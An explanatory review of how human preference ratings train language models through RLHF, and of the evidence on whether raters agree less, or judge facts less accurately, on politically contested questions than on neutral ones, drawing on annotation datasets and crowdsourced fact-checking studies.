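# How the quality of human feedback for AI training differs between neutral and politically contested questions

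## How do human ratings train a language model, and what makes a rating good?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers show human raters two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use their choices to train the model. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a good tone. Many papers call the raters annotators or labelers.

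When a prompt concerns politics, a rater's choice between two answers may depend on the rater's own political leanings as well as on the quality of the answers. Research on this effect draws partly on preference data for AI training and partly on related work, such as fact-checking and the labelling of online content.

### From the rater's screen to the trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, because a raw language model only continues text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one raw model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Next, developers collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the reward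 model scores the first model's answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In a preference pair, a rater compares two answers to the same question, such as a parent asking whether childhood vaccines are safe. Answer A summarises the evidence and mentions the rare side effects. Answer B states that opinions differ and advises seeing a doctor. The rater reads both on one screen and marks a preference on a scale. Lambert describes an early interface from the AI company Anthropic whose scale had eight points and no middle, so a rater could not declare a tie. The developers then recorded only which answer won, so a rater who barely preferred A and one who thought B dangerous produced the same record.

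The record also omits whether A was true. Lambert points out that raters often prefer an answer that is incorrect but better than the alternative on the screen.

The reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-following model with one extra layer that outputs a number, the score r. Training connects the scores to the raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

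P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change this chance, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same prompt.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. If A already leads by two points and the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.13 and the scores change little. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 2.13, and training lowers A's score and raises B's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats the formula as deliberately minimal, with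 a single score standing for whatever aspects of an answer the raters responded to. Those could include accuracy, length, politeness or political sympathy.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. The parent's question may never come up again, but the rater's choice still matters because the reward model applies the patterns it learned from that pair and thousands of others to answers that no rater has read. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model.

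Human ratings are now one of several training signals. Programs can check answers in mathematics and code, and language models produce many of the comparisons. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Human judgement matters most where no program can check the answer, as with many political prompts.

### Agreement, accuracy and slant

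Low agreement, low accuracy and slant are different faults in ratings. Agreement is how often raters give the same judgement. Accuracy is how often a judgement matches a reference answer established independently of the rater. Slant is a lean towards one political side. Researchers often look for it by measuring the partisan gap, which is the difference between two political groups' average judgements of the same item.

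Raw agreement flatters raters when one answer is much commoner than the other. Suppose that nine in ten statements in a batch are true, and that two raters, without reading anything, mark "true" at random nine times in ten. They will match on 82% of the statements. They will also be right on 82%. The usual correction is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

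Here the observed agreement and the chance agreement are both 82%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

The measures come apart in other ways too. Imagine ten raters, five from each of two parties, who judge one statement that is in fact true:

| How the ten raters answer | Agreement (share of rater pairs that match) | Accuracy | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten answer "false" | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
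| Party X answers "true", party Y "false" | 44% | 50% | 100 points |
| All of X and three of Y answer "true" | 64% | 80% | 40 points |
| Three from each party answer "true" | 47% | 60% | 0 points |

The ten raters in the top row share a misconception, which only a reference answer would reveal. When all of party X's raters and three of party Y's are correct, the pool is fairly accurate overall, but all the mistakes come from Y. A gap of zero between the parties is only weak evidence that the ratings are good. Raters who guess will show no gap on average, and a pool drawn from a single party has no gap to measure, however partisan its raters are.

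### Questions with and without a right answer

Whether anyone can measure accuracy depends on two properties of the question: whether evidence can settle it, and whether the answer signals membership of a political or social group.

A question is neutral if a person's answer reveals nothing about their politics. Some neutral questions are factual, such as what the capital of France is. Others are matters of taste that evidence cannot settle, such as which of two necklaces makes the better gift. Whether vaccines are safe is a contested factual question, because political groups give different answers even though trials and safety monitoring can answer it. Abortion is a value question. Two people may accept the same medical facts and still disagree because they give different weight to the fetus and to the woman's choice.

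Raters disagree about neutral matters of taste, such as which necklace looks better, so politics need not be the reason they disagree more about abortion than about the capital of France. A fair test compares contested facts with neutral facts, and value questions with neutral matters of taste. Real prompts rarely fit these categories neatly. A request for an essay on abortion law can contain both a factual claim about medical risk and a claim about what the law should permit, and a topic that divides parties in one country may be uncontroversial in another.

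For the necklace and for abortion, accuracy has no plain meaning until someone decides whose answer to use as the reference. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters may play. First, they may extend the designers' judgement, in which case an accurate rating is the one the designers would have given. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project largely took this approach. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Second, raters may provide evidence about a fact or about a community's beliefs. Third, they may have the authority to decide the matter as a representative group, much as a small legislature would, in which case there is no outside standard for judging their accuracy.

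A rating on abortion can therefore match company policy but misrepresent public opinion. Coyne argues that kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is a sensible check when raters stand in for designers or report facts, but not when they represent a population, because a faithful sample of a divided public should disagree.

Raters often do not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own convictions. The InstructGPT instructions, for example, asked them to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying which of these standards to use. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain the low agreement among raters in published work. This is plausible, but Coyne offers no measurement of it.

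### What more raters can and cannot do

When a question has a right answer, the standard remedy for unreliable raters is to hire more of them and take the majority answer. If five independent raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 94% of the time. With 25 such raters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. This follows from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

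When a popular misconception makes the average rater slightly less accurate than a coin flip, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each rater is right only 45% of the time, a majority of five is right about 41% of the time and a majority of 25 about 31%.

The theorem assumes that raters err independently, and people who read the same news or hold the same loyalties may not. *The Phases of Hierarchy* contains a short derivation (2026) of what this costs. If each judgement has variance v, the average of n independent judgements has variance v/n. If every pair of judgements correlates at r, the variance of the average rises to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Asking how many independent raters would give the same variance yields the effective number:

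effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation (r) of 0.2, 25 raters are worth 25/5.8, or about 4, independent raters. Adding more raters cannot raise this number above 1/r, which here is 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

The effective number describes the precision of an average, not how often a majority will be right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) stress this limit in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, where they found that ten AI graders (language models that judge answers in place of people) carried only as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. Suppose, adapting an example from *The Phases of Hierarchy*, that 25 raters are each right 80% of the time. They all repeat one shared opinion on a fifth of the items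 and judge the rest independently, so any two of them correlate at 0.2. Their majority is nearly always right on the independent items and right 80% of the time on the shared ones, or about 96% overall. That is better than four or five independent raters would do, but hiring more raters would not raise it past 96%, because the remaining errors all come from the shared opinion.

Correlation also makes unanimous agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of fourteen advisers who were each right 70% of the time. When the correlation built into the simulation was 0.5, all fourteen were wrong on about one item in 66. Independent advisers would all be wrong on about one item in twenty million.

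Real panels show the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine AI graders on a politically neutral task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found an effective number of about two. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. For human panels of ten on this and two similar tasks, Kohli estimated an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8. The human estimate is rough because Kohli drew the ten labels from the pooled answers of 100 people and treated the people as interchangeable. This method cannot detect blocs of like-minded raters, which are the main worry on political topics.

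Suppose ten raters compare two answers to a political prompt, and six prefer A while four prefer B. The Bradley–Terry formula gives A the same modest lead whatever the reason for the split. If the four were careless or undecided and might choose differently tomorrow, the split is random noise, and more raters would average it out. If the six have absorbed the same false claim, they share an error, and developers need different raters, better evidence or a different task. If nobody is mistaken and the raters simply want different things, more raters would measure the split more precisely without resolving it, and developers would have to choose whose view to follow or find a way to keep both.

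Raters who seem careless can also be biased in one direction. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which looks like random noise. In a second dataset, where raters scored how harmful prompts were, the less consistent raters were also more lenient, by about 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. The authors leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

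The question is therefore how much random noise, shared error and legitimate difference politically contested topics add to the ratings.

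## Do raters agree less when the topic is political?

Raters agree less on some political topics than on others, but nobody appears to have measured whether they agree less on political preference pairs than on comparable neutral ones. In the closest available evidence, people labelling social media comments agreed much less on some immigration topics, but party membership accounted for little of the disagreement.

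Raters are inconsistent about ordinary questions too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, asked ten people to repeat a total of 75 comparisons they had made three days earlier. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". If people match their own earlier choices only about two-thirds of the time, two different people will rarely agree much more often than that, whatever the topic.

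### Agreement from topic to topic

The most detailed breakdown by topic concerns hate speech rather than preference data. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected user comments from the official TikTok accounts of six German political parties. Six paid raters labelled 5,000 comments that a language model had identified as about immigration. They answered yes or no to whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as "anti-immigrant" if both answers were yes.

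At least three raters labelled each of 1,200 comments, so the researchers could compare agreement across topics that an algorithm found in the text. The table gives some of their results. Alpha is related to kappa and also corrects for chance agreement, and it works when the number of raters varies.

| Topic | Comments | Pairs of raters who agreed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal violence | 16 | 56.0% | 0.08 |
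| Border control | 13 | 60.8% | 0.06 |
| Refugees and asylum | 20 | 65.0% | 0.25 |
| Islam | 10 | 68.5% | 0.15 |
| Migration policy | 48 | 72.9% | 0.51 |
| Rejection rhetoric | 12 | 91.7% | −0.03 |
| Support for the AfD, an anti-immigration party | 108 | 95.1% | 0.50 |
| All 1,200 comments | 1,200 | 80.0% | 0.46 |

Hakimi and colleagues describe the topics with 56–69% agreement as contested and those with 91–95% as clear-cut. The contrast shrinks after correction for chance, because raters called only 2–8% of the pro-AfD comments anti-immigrant and so would agree on most of them by chance. Migration policy has much lower raw agreement than the pro-AfD comments but almost the same alpha. The four contested topics still have low alphas, but they contain only 59 comments in total, too few for precise estimates.

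Every topic in the table is political, so the study can't show how well the same raters would have agreed on non-political comments. The words "contested" and "clear-cut" also seem to describe how much the raters agreed, rather than a separate measure of controversy. Comments cheering for the AfD are strongly partisan, yet raters had little trouble deciding that most of them did not attack immigrants. In fact-checking, where political and non-political articles can be compared, raters do agree less about the political ones.

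Some of the disagreement came from one strict rater, who labelled 65% of the comments on welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant, while the other five labelled between 18% and 33%. The same rater was no stricter than the others on pro-AfD comments. The researchers did not screen raters for their politics, so the high rate could reflect a political conviction or a broad reading of "portrayed negatively".

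### Agreement within and between parties

If politics drives disagreement, raters from opposing parties should disagree more than raters from the same party. For *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Stanley, Datta and colleagues recruited 201 Americans, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and Independents, to label 2,000 YouTube comments about COVID-19 vaccination. One rater from each group labelled each comment, recording whose experience it described (the writer's, another person's or nobody's in particular), whether that person had received a vaccine, and whether the comment expressed regret.

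Party affected the label for whose experience the comment described (p < 0.001), but the researchers found no systematic effect on the more factual label, vaccination status (p = 0.43), or on regret (p = 0.21). The label with the party effect also had the highest agreement, with a kappa of 0.51 against 0.43 for vaccination status and 0.45 for regret. Both findings can hold because the party effect is tiny. If the test used all 6,000 ratings, the association is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V).

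Republicans and Independents agreed least on regret, with a kappa of 0.37, compared with 0.42 for Democrats and Republicans and 0.50 for Democrats and Independents. But the raters were reporting what a commenter had said, not judging whether vaccines are safe or whether a chatbot had answered a question about them well. A politically charged subject may not divide raters much when the parties have no position on the specific question.

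Raters have more room for political judgement when deciding whether a comment is offensive. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, measured agreement within and between political groups on two existing datasets. One contains 2,338 comments, rated for offensiveness, on videos from American cable news channels. The other contains comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, rated for toxicity, of which the researchers used 5,000. Both measures in the table correct for chance agreement.

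| Raters | Cable news: within the group | Cable news: with everyone else | Toxicity: within the group | Toxicity: with everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Republicans | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Independents | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Agreement is low throughout these datasets, and sharing a party raises it only slightly, if at all. Republicans agreed a little more with non-Republicans than with one another. One cable news comment mocked Democrats over COVID-19 deaths and abortion. About two-thirds of the Democrats who rated it found it offensive, compared with 78% of the Republicans and all of the Independents. Most of the disagreement is therefore between individuals within each group, so raters from a single party would still disagree a great deal.

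The small differences between groups are uncertain. When Pandita and colleagues removed 25 low-scoring raters from the cable news data, seven statistically significant results disappeared and seven new ones appeared, about as many as chance would produce. Agreement among Democrats also rose from 0.18 to 0.24, a bigger change than the gap between parties. Some of this increase was inevitable, because raters who disagree with others get lower scores.

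Raters of the cable news comments also predicted what members of other political groups would find offensive. This method, called vicarious annotation, can help separate people who misread a comment from people who understand how others see it but apply a different standard. Pandita and colleagues compared the most common prediction for each comment with the target group's most common answer. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.25 when Democrats predicted Republicans' answers and 0.33 when Republicans predicted Democrats'. Independents reached 0.35 for both parties. None of the groups knew the others' standards well. Republicans also agreed with one another slightly more about what Democrats would find offensive than about what they found offensive themselves, which may mean they shared a stereotype.

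Political leaning can shift average ratings without much changing how closely raters agree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), people rated answers from language models. Conservatives rated the answers 27.9% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, but politics had no such effect on toxicity ratings. The percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. The difference by race was larger, with Black participants rating the answers 58% more sensitive than White participants did.

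### The same raters on neutral and political questions

A direct test would have the same people rate neutral and political items, then compare their agreement on each. An early dataset on chatbot safety comes close. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 Americans to judge the safety of 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. They discarded 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, leaving 104 who had each judged all 350. In-house experts classed 14% of the conversations (about 49) as political and more than 40% as benign.

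However, Aroyo and colleagues compared groups of raters by race, gender and age rather than comparing topics, and they did not record the raters' politics. The benign conversations would also make a poor control, because all the conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot and most of the benign ones were banter. The questionnaire treated engaging with a controversial topic as a possible safety problem in itself, which gave raters an extra reason to disagree about political conversations.

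PRISM, a dataset of real preference ratings, has a neutral baseline by design. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded 8,011 conversations between them and 21 language models. They asked each person to hold two conversations of each of three types:

- **Unguided:** the person could talk about anything.
- **Values-guided:** the topic had to be "something important to you or that represents your values".
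- **Controversy-guided:** the topic had to be controversial, or one on which people in the person's community, culture or country would disagree.

The participant wrote an opening prompt, and up to four models replied. The participant then scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what made a reply good.

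The instructions changed what people talked about. Unguided conversations were more often about popular culture, recipes and travel, values-guided ones about relationships, job searches and religion, and controversy-guided ones about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict. The ranking of the models changed too. A small open model, zephyr-7b, did well in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. Participants also gave lower scores to replies that refused to engage, although refusals, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

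Yet PRISM provides little evidence about agreement, because participants wrote their own prompts. One person might score four replies about abortion law while another scores four different replies about a border dispute. If their scores differ, the cause could be the people, the prompts or the replies. In a few cases, several participants wrote nearly identical prompts. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed in these cases, but there are too few of them to compare neutral and contested questions.

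*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a preference dataset in which at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers could sort those prompts by political content and test whether raters agree less on the political ones, a comparison that PRISM does not allow.

In OpenAI's CoVal dataset, multiple people ranked answers to the same prompts, but there are no neutral questions for comparison. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts and ranked four answers to each (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose all the prompts because values matter to the answer. One prompt was about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy.

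An earlier analysis from the same project, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), found that participants' rankings matched those of a language model applying the company's written rules about 80% of the time. The mismatches were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Because the analysis compared participants' rankings with the company's rules, participants could have agreed closely with one another on a political prompt and still departed from those rules.

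No published study appears to have given the same raters neutral and contested preference pairs that are otherwise matched. Such a study could use questions about the safety of childhood vaccines and the safety of a common painkiller, with answers of the same length, format and degree of caution, and have some raters repeat their judgements a few days later. If raters agreed less with each other on the contested pairs but were just as consistent with themselves, the drop in agreement would come from settled differences between them. If they were also less consistent with themselves, at least part of the drop would be noise.

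### How much political disagreement a preference dataset contains

In general preference data, raters mostly disagree about style and unclear requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people compared the same pair of answers, mostly to requests from real users. Raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which no one had more than a slight preference. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

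The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a likely cause of 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and unclear requests were a likely cause of 20% and 22%. Politics was not one of their categories, though their examples of disputes about refusals included a video game about overthrowing the American government and a hostile question about Latinos.

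Disputes about refusals give a rough idea of how much disagreement is political. In MultiPref, 5% of disputes set a refusal against a compliant answer and 20% set one refusal against another. Even if all of these were political and none overlapped, they would make up about 10% of all pairs. In HelpSteer2, the same calculation gives about 1%. The true share could be higher, because raters can also disagree about political answers that don't refuse anything. For example, a dispute that seems to be about length may be about a caveat that one side thinks essential and the other thinks evasive. Still, political disagreement probably affects a small part of a general-purpose dataset, and removing it would leave most of the disagreement. It could matter far more for a developer training a model specifically on political questions.

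Published datasets can also understate disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five ratings for each pair and kept the three that agreed most closely. If political pairs receive more outlying ratings than other pairs, this rule removes more disagreement from them, and anyone who later measures agreement by topic will underestimate the difference.

### Whether low agreement means low quality

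Low agreement is often a sign of careless work, but it has other causes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups them into features of the text, the task and the raters, and notes that they interact. For instance, different social groups may read an ambiguous sentence differently. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends reducing noise from lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, but recording disagreement that reflects people's beliefs.

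Some items are hard to label. Hakimi and colleagues asked an independent expert to relabel 120 of the TikTok comments without seeing the raters' answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 96.3% of the comments where the raters had been unanimous and 71.8% of those where they had split. In one comment that split the raters, the writer said that the AfD was against criminal Ukrainians. All six raters saw a reference to immigrants, but two did not think it portrayed immigrants negatively. A careful reader could defend either answer. The majority label on such comments is less reliable, but those who disagreed with it are not necessarily bad raters.

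*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) also suggests that the difficulty of the item matters. Across four labelling tasks, the amount of disagreement among human raters about a text was the best predictor of whether a language model matched them. Their demographic group was a weaker predictor. This result is partly inevitable, because a single label cannot match every rater when they disagree.

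Vague instructions lower agreement as well. In a pilot for the TikTok study, ten raters answered a single question, whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their kappa was 0.18. The six raters in the main study answered two separate questions and reached an alpha of 0.43 to 0.49. The wording may not explain the whole difference, since the raters were different people and the researchers had dropped one candidate for agreeing too little with the rest. But the pilot raters seem to have disagreed about where criticism of a policy becomes hostility to a group.

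The same problem arose in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), where three people classified prompts by topic, intent and stance. They did not consistently treat value-laden questions as requests for an opinion, which lowered their agreement on intent. In contrast, human graders agreed 85% of the time when they judged whether political answers were even-handed, which is a narrower task than choosing the better answer.

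Measured agreement also depends on the choice of scale. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), two raters scored 95 passages on political topics on a five-point scale. They gave the same score 62.1% of the time and came within one point 89.5% of the time. The paper concludes that they differed almost entirely about intensity rather than direction. That is a little generous, since about ten of the 36 disagreements were wider than one point, but the exact agreement rate clearly makes the raters look further apart than they were.

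Finally, raters may apply different standards, which the direction of their disagreement can help reveal. In the DICES data, the experts and the majority of ordinary raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe, while only the ordinary raters called another 4% unsafe. Random mistakes would have split more evenly, so the experts probably had a stricter standard of safety. But inattentive raters who clicked "no" to every question would produce the same imbalance, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet separate sincere differences of belief from error.

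Individual judgements that look noisy can still contain a common preference. Hitzig and colleagues built a score from the criteria that CoVal participants wrote for a good answer, then tested it on new answers to 140 of the value-laden prompts. The score correctly predicted which of two answers an individual preferred in a little over 60% of cases, and which one ranked higher in the crowd's average ranking in about 75%. Averaging removed some of the noise in individual rankings, but it also removed any minority view.

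## Are raters less accurate about politically contested facts?

Preference data rarely includes the reference answers needed to measure accuracy, but studies of crowdsourced fact-checking do. In these studies, ordinary people and professional fact-checkers judge whether the same news stories or politicians' claims are true. The task is simpler than choosing between two chatbot answers, because raters can ignore tone, length and helpfulness. But it is the closest available test of whether people misjudge facts more often when they are political.

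### Political and non-political news

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) compared lay raters with professionals on 207 news articles. The articles came from Facebook, which had used software that favoured posts that were about civic or health topics, looked likely to mislead or were spreading widely. Facebook labelled 109 of the articles as political.

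Three freelance fact-checkers read each article in full and researched its central claim online before rating it. The 1,128 lay raters were Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each saw only the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles and spent about 36 seconds per article. Half the lay raters also saw the publisher's web address. Everyone rated the articles on seven scales, including how true, reliable and unbiased they were, and the researchers averaged the seven ratings into one score.

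The three professional fact-checkers all chose the same category (true, misleading, false or not sure) for only 49% of the articles. The average correlation between their scores was 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The political claims may have been vaguer, or the fact-checkers' own politics may have influenced their scores. When the researchers reviewed a trial batch with them, they found that the disagreements were reasoned rather than careless mistakes.

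Allen and colleagues created politically balanced crowds by repeatedly drawing equal numbers of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning raters and averaging their scores. The average score of 22 raters who had seen the publisher correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. Crowds matched the fact-checkers equally well on political and non-political articles, which is the most direct evidence that political content doesn't make a balanced crowd less accurate. This evidence is slightly stronger because the fact-checkers agreed less with each other about political articles, which made their average a noisier reference and should have lowered the crowd's correlation.

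The study also concluded that small crowds can match professionals, since 0.66 is higher than the 0.62 at which the fact-checkers correlated with one another across all the articles. That comparison flatters the crowd. The crowd had to match the average of three people, which is less noisy than any one person's scores. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with the three as well as they agreed with each other would correlate with their average at

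0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.72

By this estimate the crowd came close to a professional but did not beat one.

Allen and colleagues also tested whether the crowd could pick out the articles that most of the fact-checkers called true. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true article scores higher than a randomly chosen one that is not true. Guessing gives 0.5. A balanced crowd of 26 reached 0.86 when raters saw the publisher and 0.83 when they did not. The crowd did not do significantly worse on political articles.

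Agreement among the professionals made a much bigger difference. On the 102 articles where all three gave the same verdict, the AUC was between 0.90 and 0.92. On the 105 where they split, it was between 0.74 and 0.78. Part of this gap comes from errors in the professionals' verdicts rather than the crowd's, because a two-to-one verdict is more likely to be wrong than a unanimous one.

Raters who leaned Democratic agreed with the fact-checkers more than those who leaned Republican did, even on non-political articles. Raters who knew more about politics also agreed with the fact-checkers more, as did those who scored higher on puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and both patterns held within each party. The sample was not nationally representative, so the party gap may be larger or smaller among Americans in general.

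### Fresh news and politicians' statements

Godel and colleagues ran a similar study in the same year and got worse results. *A Modest Ox*, their commentary in Tech Policy Press, describes how they picked popular new articles every day for 39 days from three groups of low-quality sources: left-leaning, right-leaning and neither. They sent each article to professional fact-checkers and about 90 American adults.

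| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 207 from mainstream and low-quality sources | 135 from low-quality sources |
| Age when rated | Often months or years | Up to 72 hours |
| What lay raters saw | Headline and opening sentence | Full article |
| How the crowd's answers became one | Average score | Most common answer |
| Crowd's match with the professionals | Correlation of 0.66 (22 raters) | Below 63% of articles |
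| Professionals' match with each other | Correlation of 0.62 | 72.8% of articles |

The choice of articles probably explains much of the difference. In unpublished work, Godel and colleagues found that people judge mainstream news better than news from low-quality sources. Timing matters too, because the facts behind an old story are usually well established and some raters may remember how it turned out. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of 67 papers, Pfänder and Altay (2025) found a similar pattern in the three papers that collected headlines automatically as they appeared. People in those studies were worse than average at telling true news from false and tended to believe too much.

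The benchmarks also differ. Godel and colleagues compared one professional with the most common verdict of the others, a test close to the one they gave the crowd. Allen and colleagues compared professionals in pairs, which sets a lower benchmark. In Godel and colleagues' data, better ways of combining the ratings closed most of the remaining gap. The best machine-learning methods reached 68%, against a professional benchmark of 69.4% on the articles used for that test. None of these figures separates political from non-political articles, so the results could be poor because recent, dubious news is hard to judge, whatever its subject.

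Politicians' statements might be harder to judge accurately, because the speaker's name can tell raters which side a claim belongs to. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) asked about 600 Americans to judge 120 statements by American politicians and 60 by Australian ones. Raters saw the speaker's name and had to find a web page to support each verdict. Agreement between raters was very low, with an alpha between 0.07 and 0.13. Averages of ten ratings could not reliably separate neighbouring grades on the six-grade scale used by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, but they clearly separated the truer half of the scale from the falser half.

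The Australian statements come close to a neutral comparison, since few Americans would know which party an Australian politician belongs to. The crowd seemed to do better on them. But the Australian fact-checkers used three grades instead of six, which makes the verdicts easier to match, so the difference may have nothing to do with politics.

Better task design can make raters more accurate about political statements. In *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on two earlier studies of politicians' statements, in which crowds had matched the experts only about 57–63% of the time. They recruited 200 raters from Prolific, a platform with a better reputation for data quality, gave each rater fewer statements, presented the task one step at a time and used recent statements, all from 2022. The average of ten ratings matched PolitiFact's verdict,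 reduced to true or false, for 81.7% of 120 statements. The researchers changed several things at once and cannot say which of them helped, but the size of the improvement suggests that the earlier crowds' poor results came at least partly from the set-up rather than the political subject matter.

Recent evidence is limited. In *Monitoring misinformation, building discernment*, Kruger, Howe and Saletta (2026) trained volunteers to report and classify misleading posts during Australia's 2025 federal election. The volunteers' verdicts matched an independent assessor's 81% of the time, but the check covered only 30 posts, most of them false, and kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.42. The volunteers also leaned left and could see each other's verdicts. Nobody appears to have repeated Allen and colleagues' comparison of political and non-political news in 2025 or 2026.

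### Whose verdict counts as correct?

These studies mostly treat the verdicts of professional fact-checkers as correct, but many people don't trust those verdicts. In a poll cited by Allen and colleagues, 70% of Republicans and 50% of Americans overall thought that fact-checkers were biased. In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, replaced professional fact-checkers with notes from users. That change prompted *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on both systems. It found that people generally trust professionals more, but that distrust is common where people see them as partisan. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (2025) found that Republicans rated expert panels as less legitimate than Democrats did, but still more legitimate than panels of ordinary people.

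Distrust of fact-checkers does not prove that they are biased, but the objection is serious because if they lean left, Democrats will agree with them more often even if Republicans are just as accurate.

Allen and colleagues repeated their main analyses with ratings from four professional journalists who had covered American politics, in place of those from the original three freelance fact-checkers. The journalists' average rating correlated at 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average, and the main results held. The results therefore don't depend on the quirks of the three fact-checkers, but they could still reflect a slant that journalists and fact-checkers share.

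Another reply is to rely on clear-cut cases, where a fact-checker's politics is less likely to affect the verdict. The crowds that did so well on the unanimous articles were half Republican-leaning, so the verdicts were not ones that only Democrats would accept. Separate organisations also tend to reach the same conclusion. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact judged statements by Donald Trump, and found only moderate agreement on how deceptive the statements were but almost complete agreement on the basic verdict. Unanimity still gives little protection against errors that everyone on the panel is prone to make.

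Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check. If most of the false claims in a test favour Republicans, a tendency to believe one's own side would make Republicans look less accurate, even if all the fact-checkers' verdicts were right. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* repeats its analysis with politically matched items to address this problem. Democrats were still better at telling true from false. Strong Democrats did better than weak ones, while strong Republicans did worse than weak ones.

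The party gap on non-political articles is further evidence that slanted verdicts don't explain everything, because raters should have less room for slant there. However, some of the articles in Allen and colleagues' study were about crime, health or social issues, which can divide the parties even when an article isn't labeled "political."

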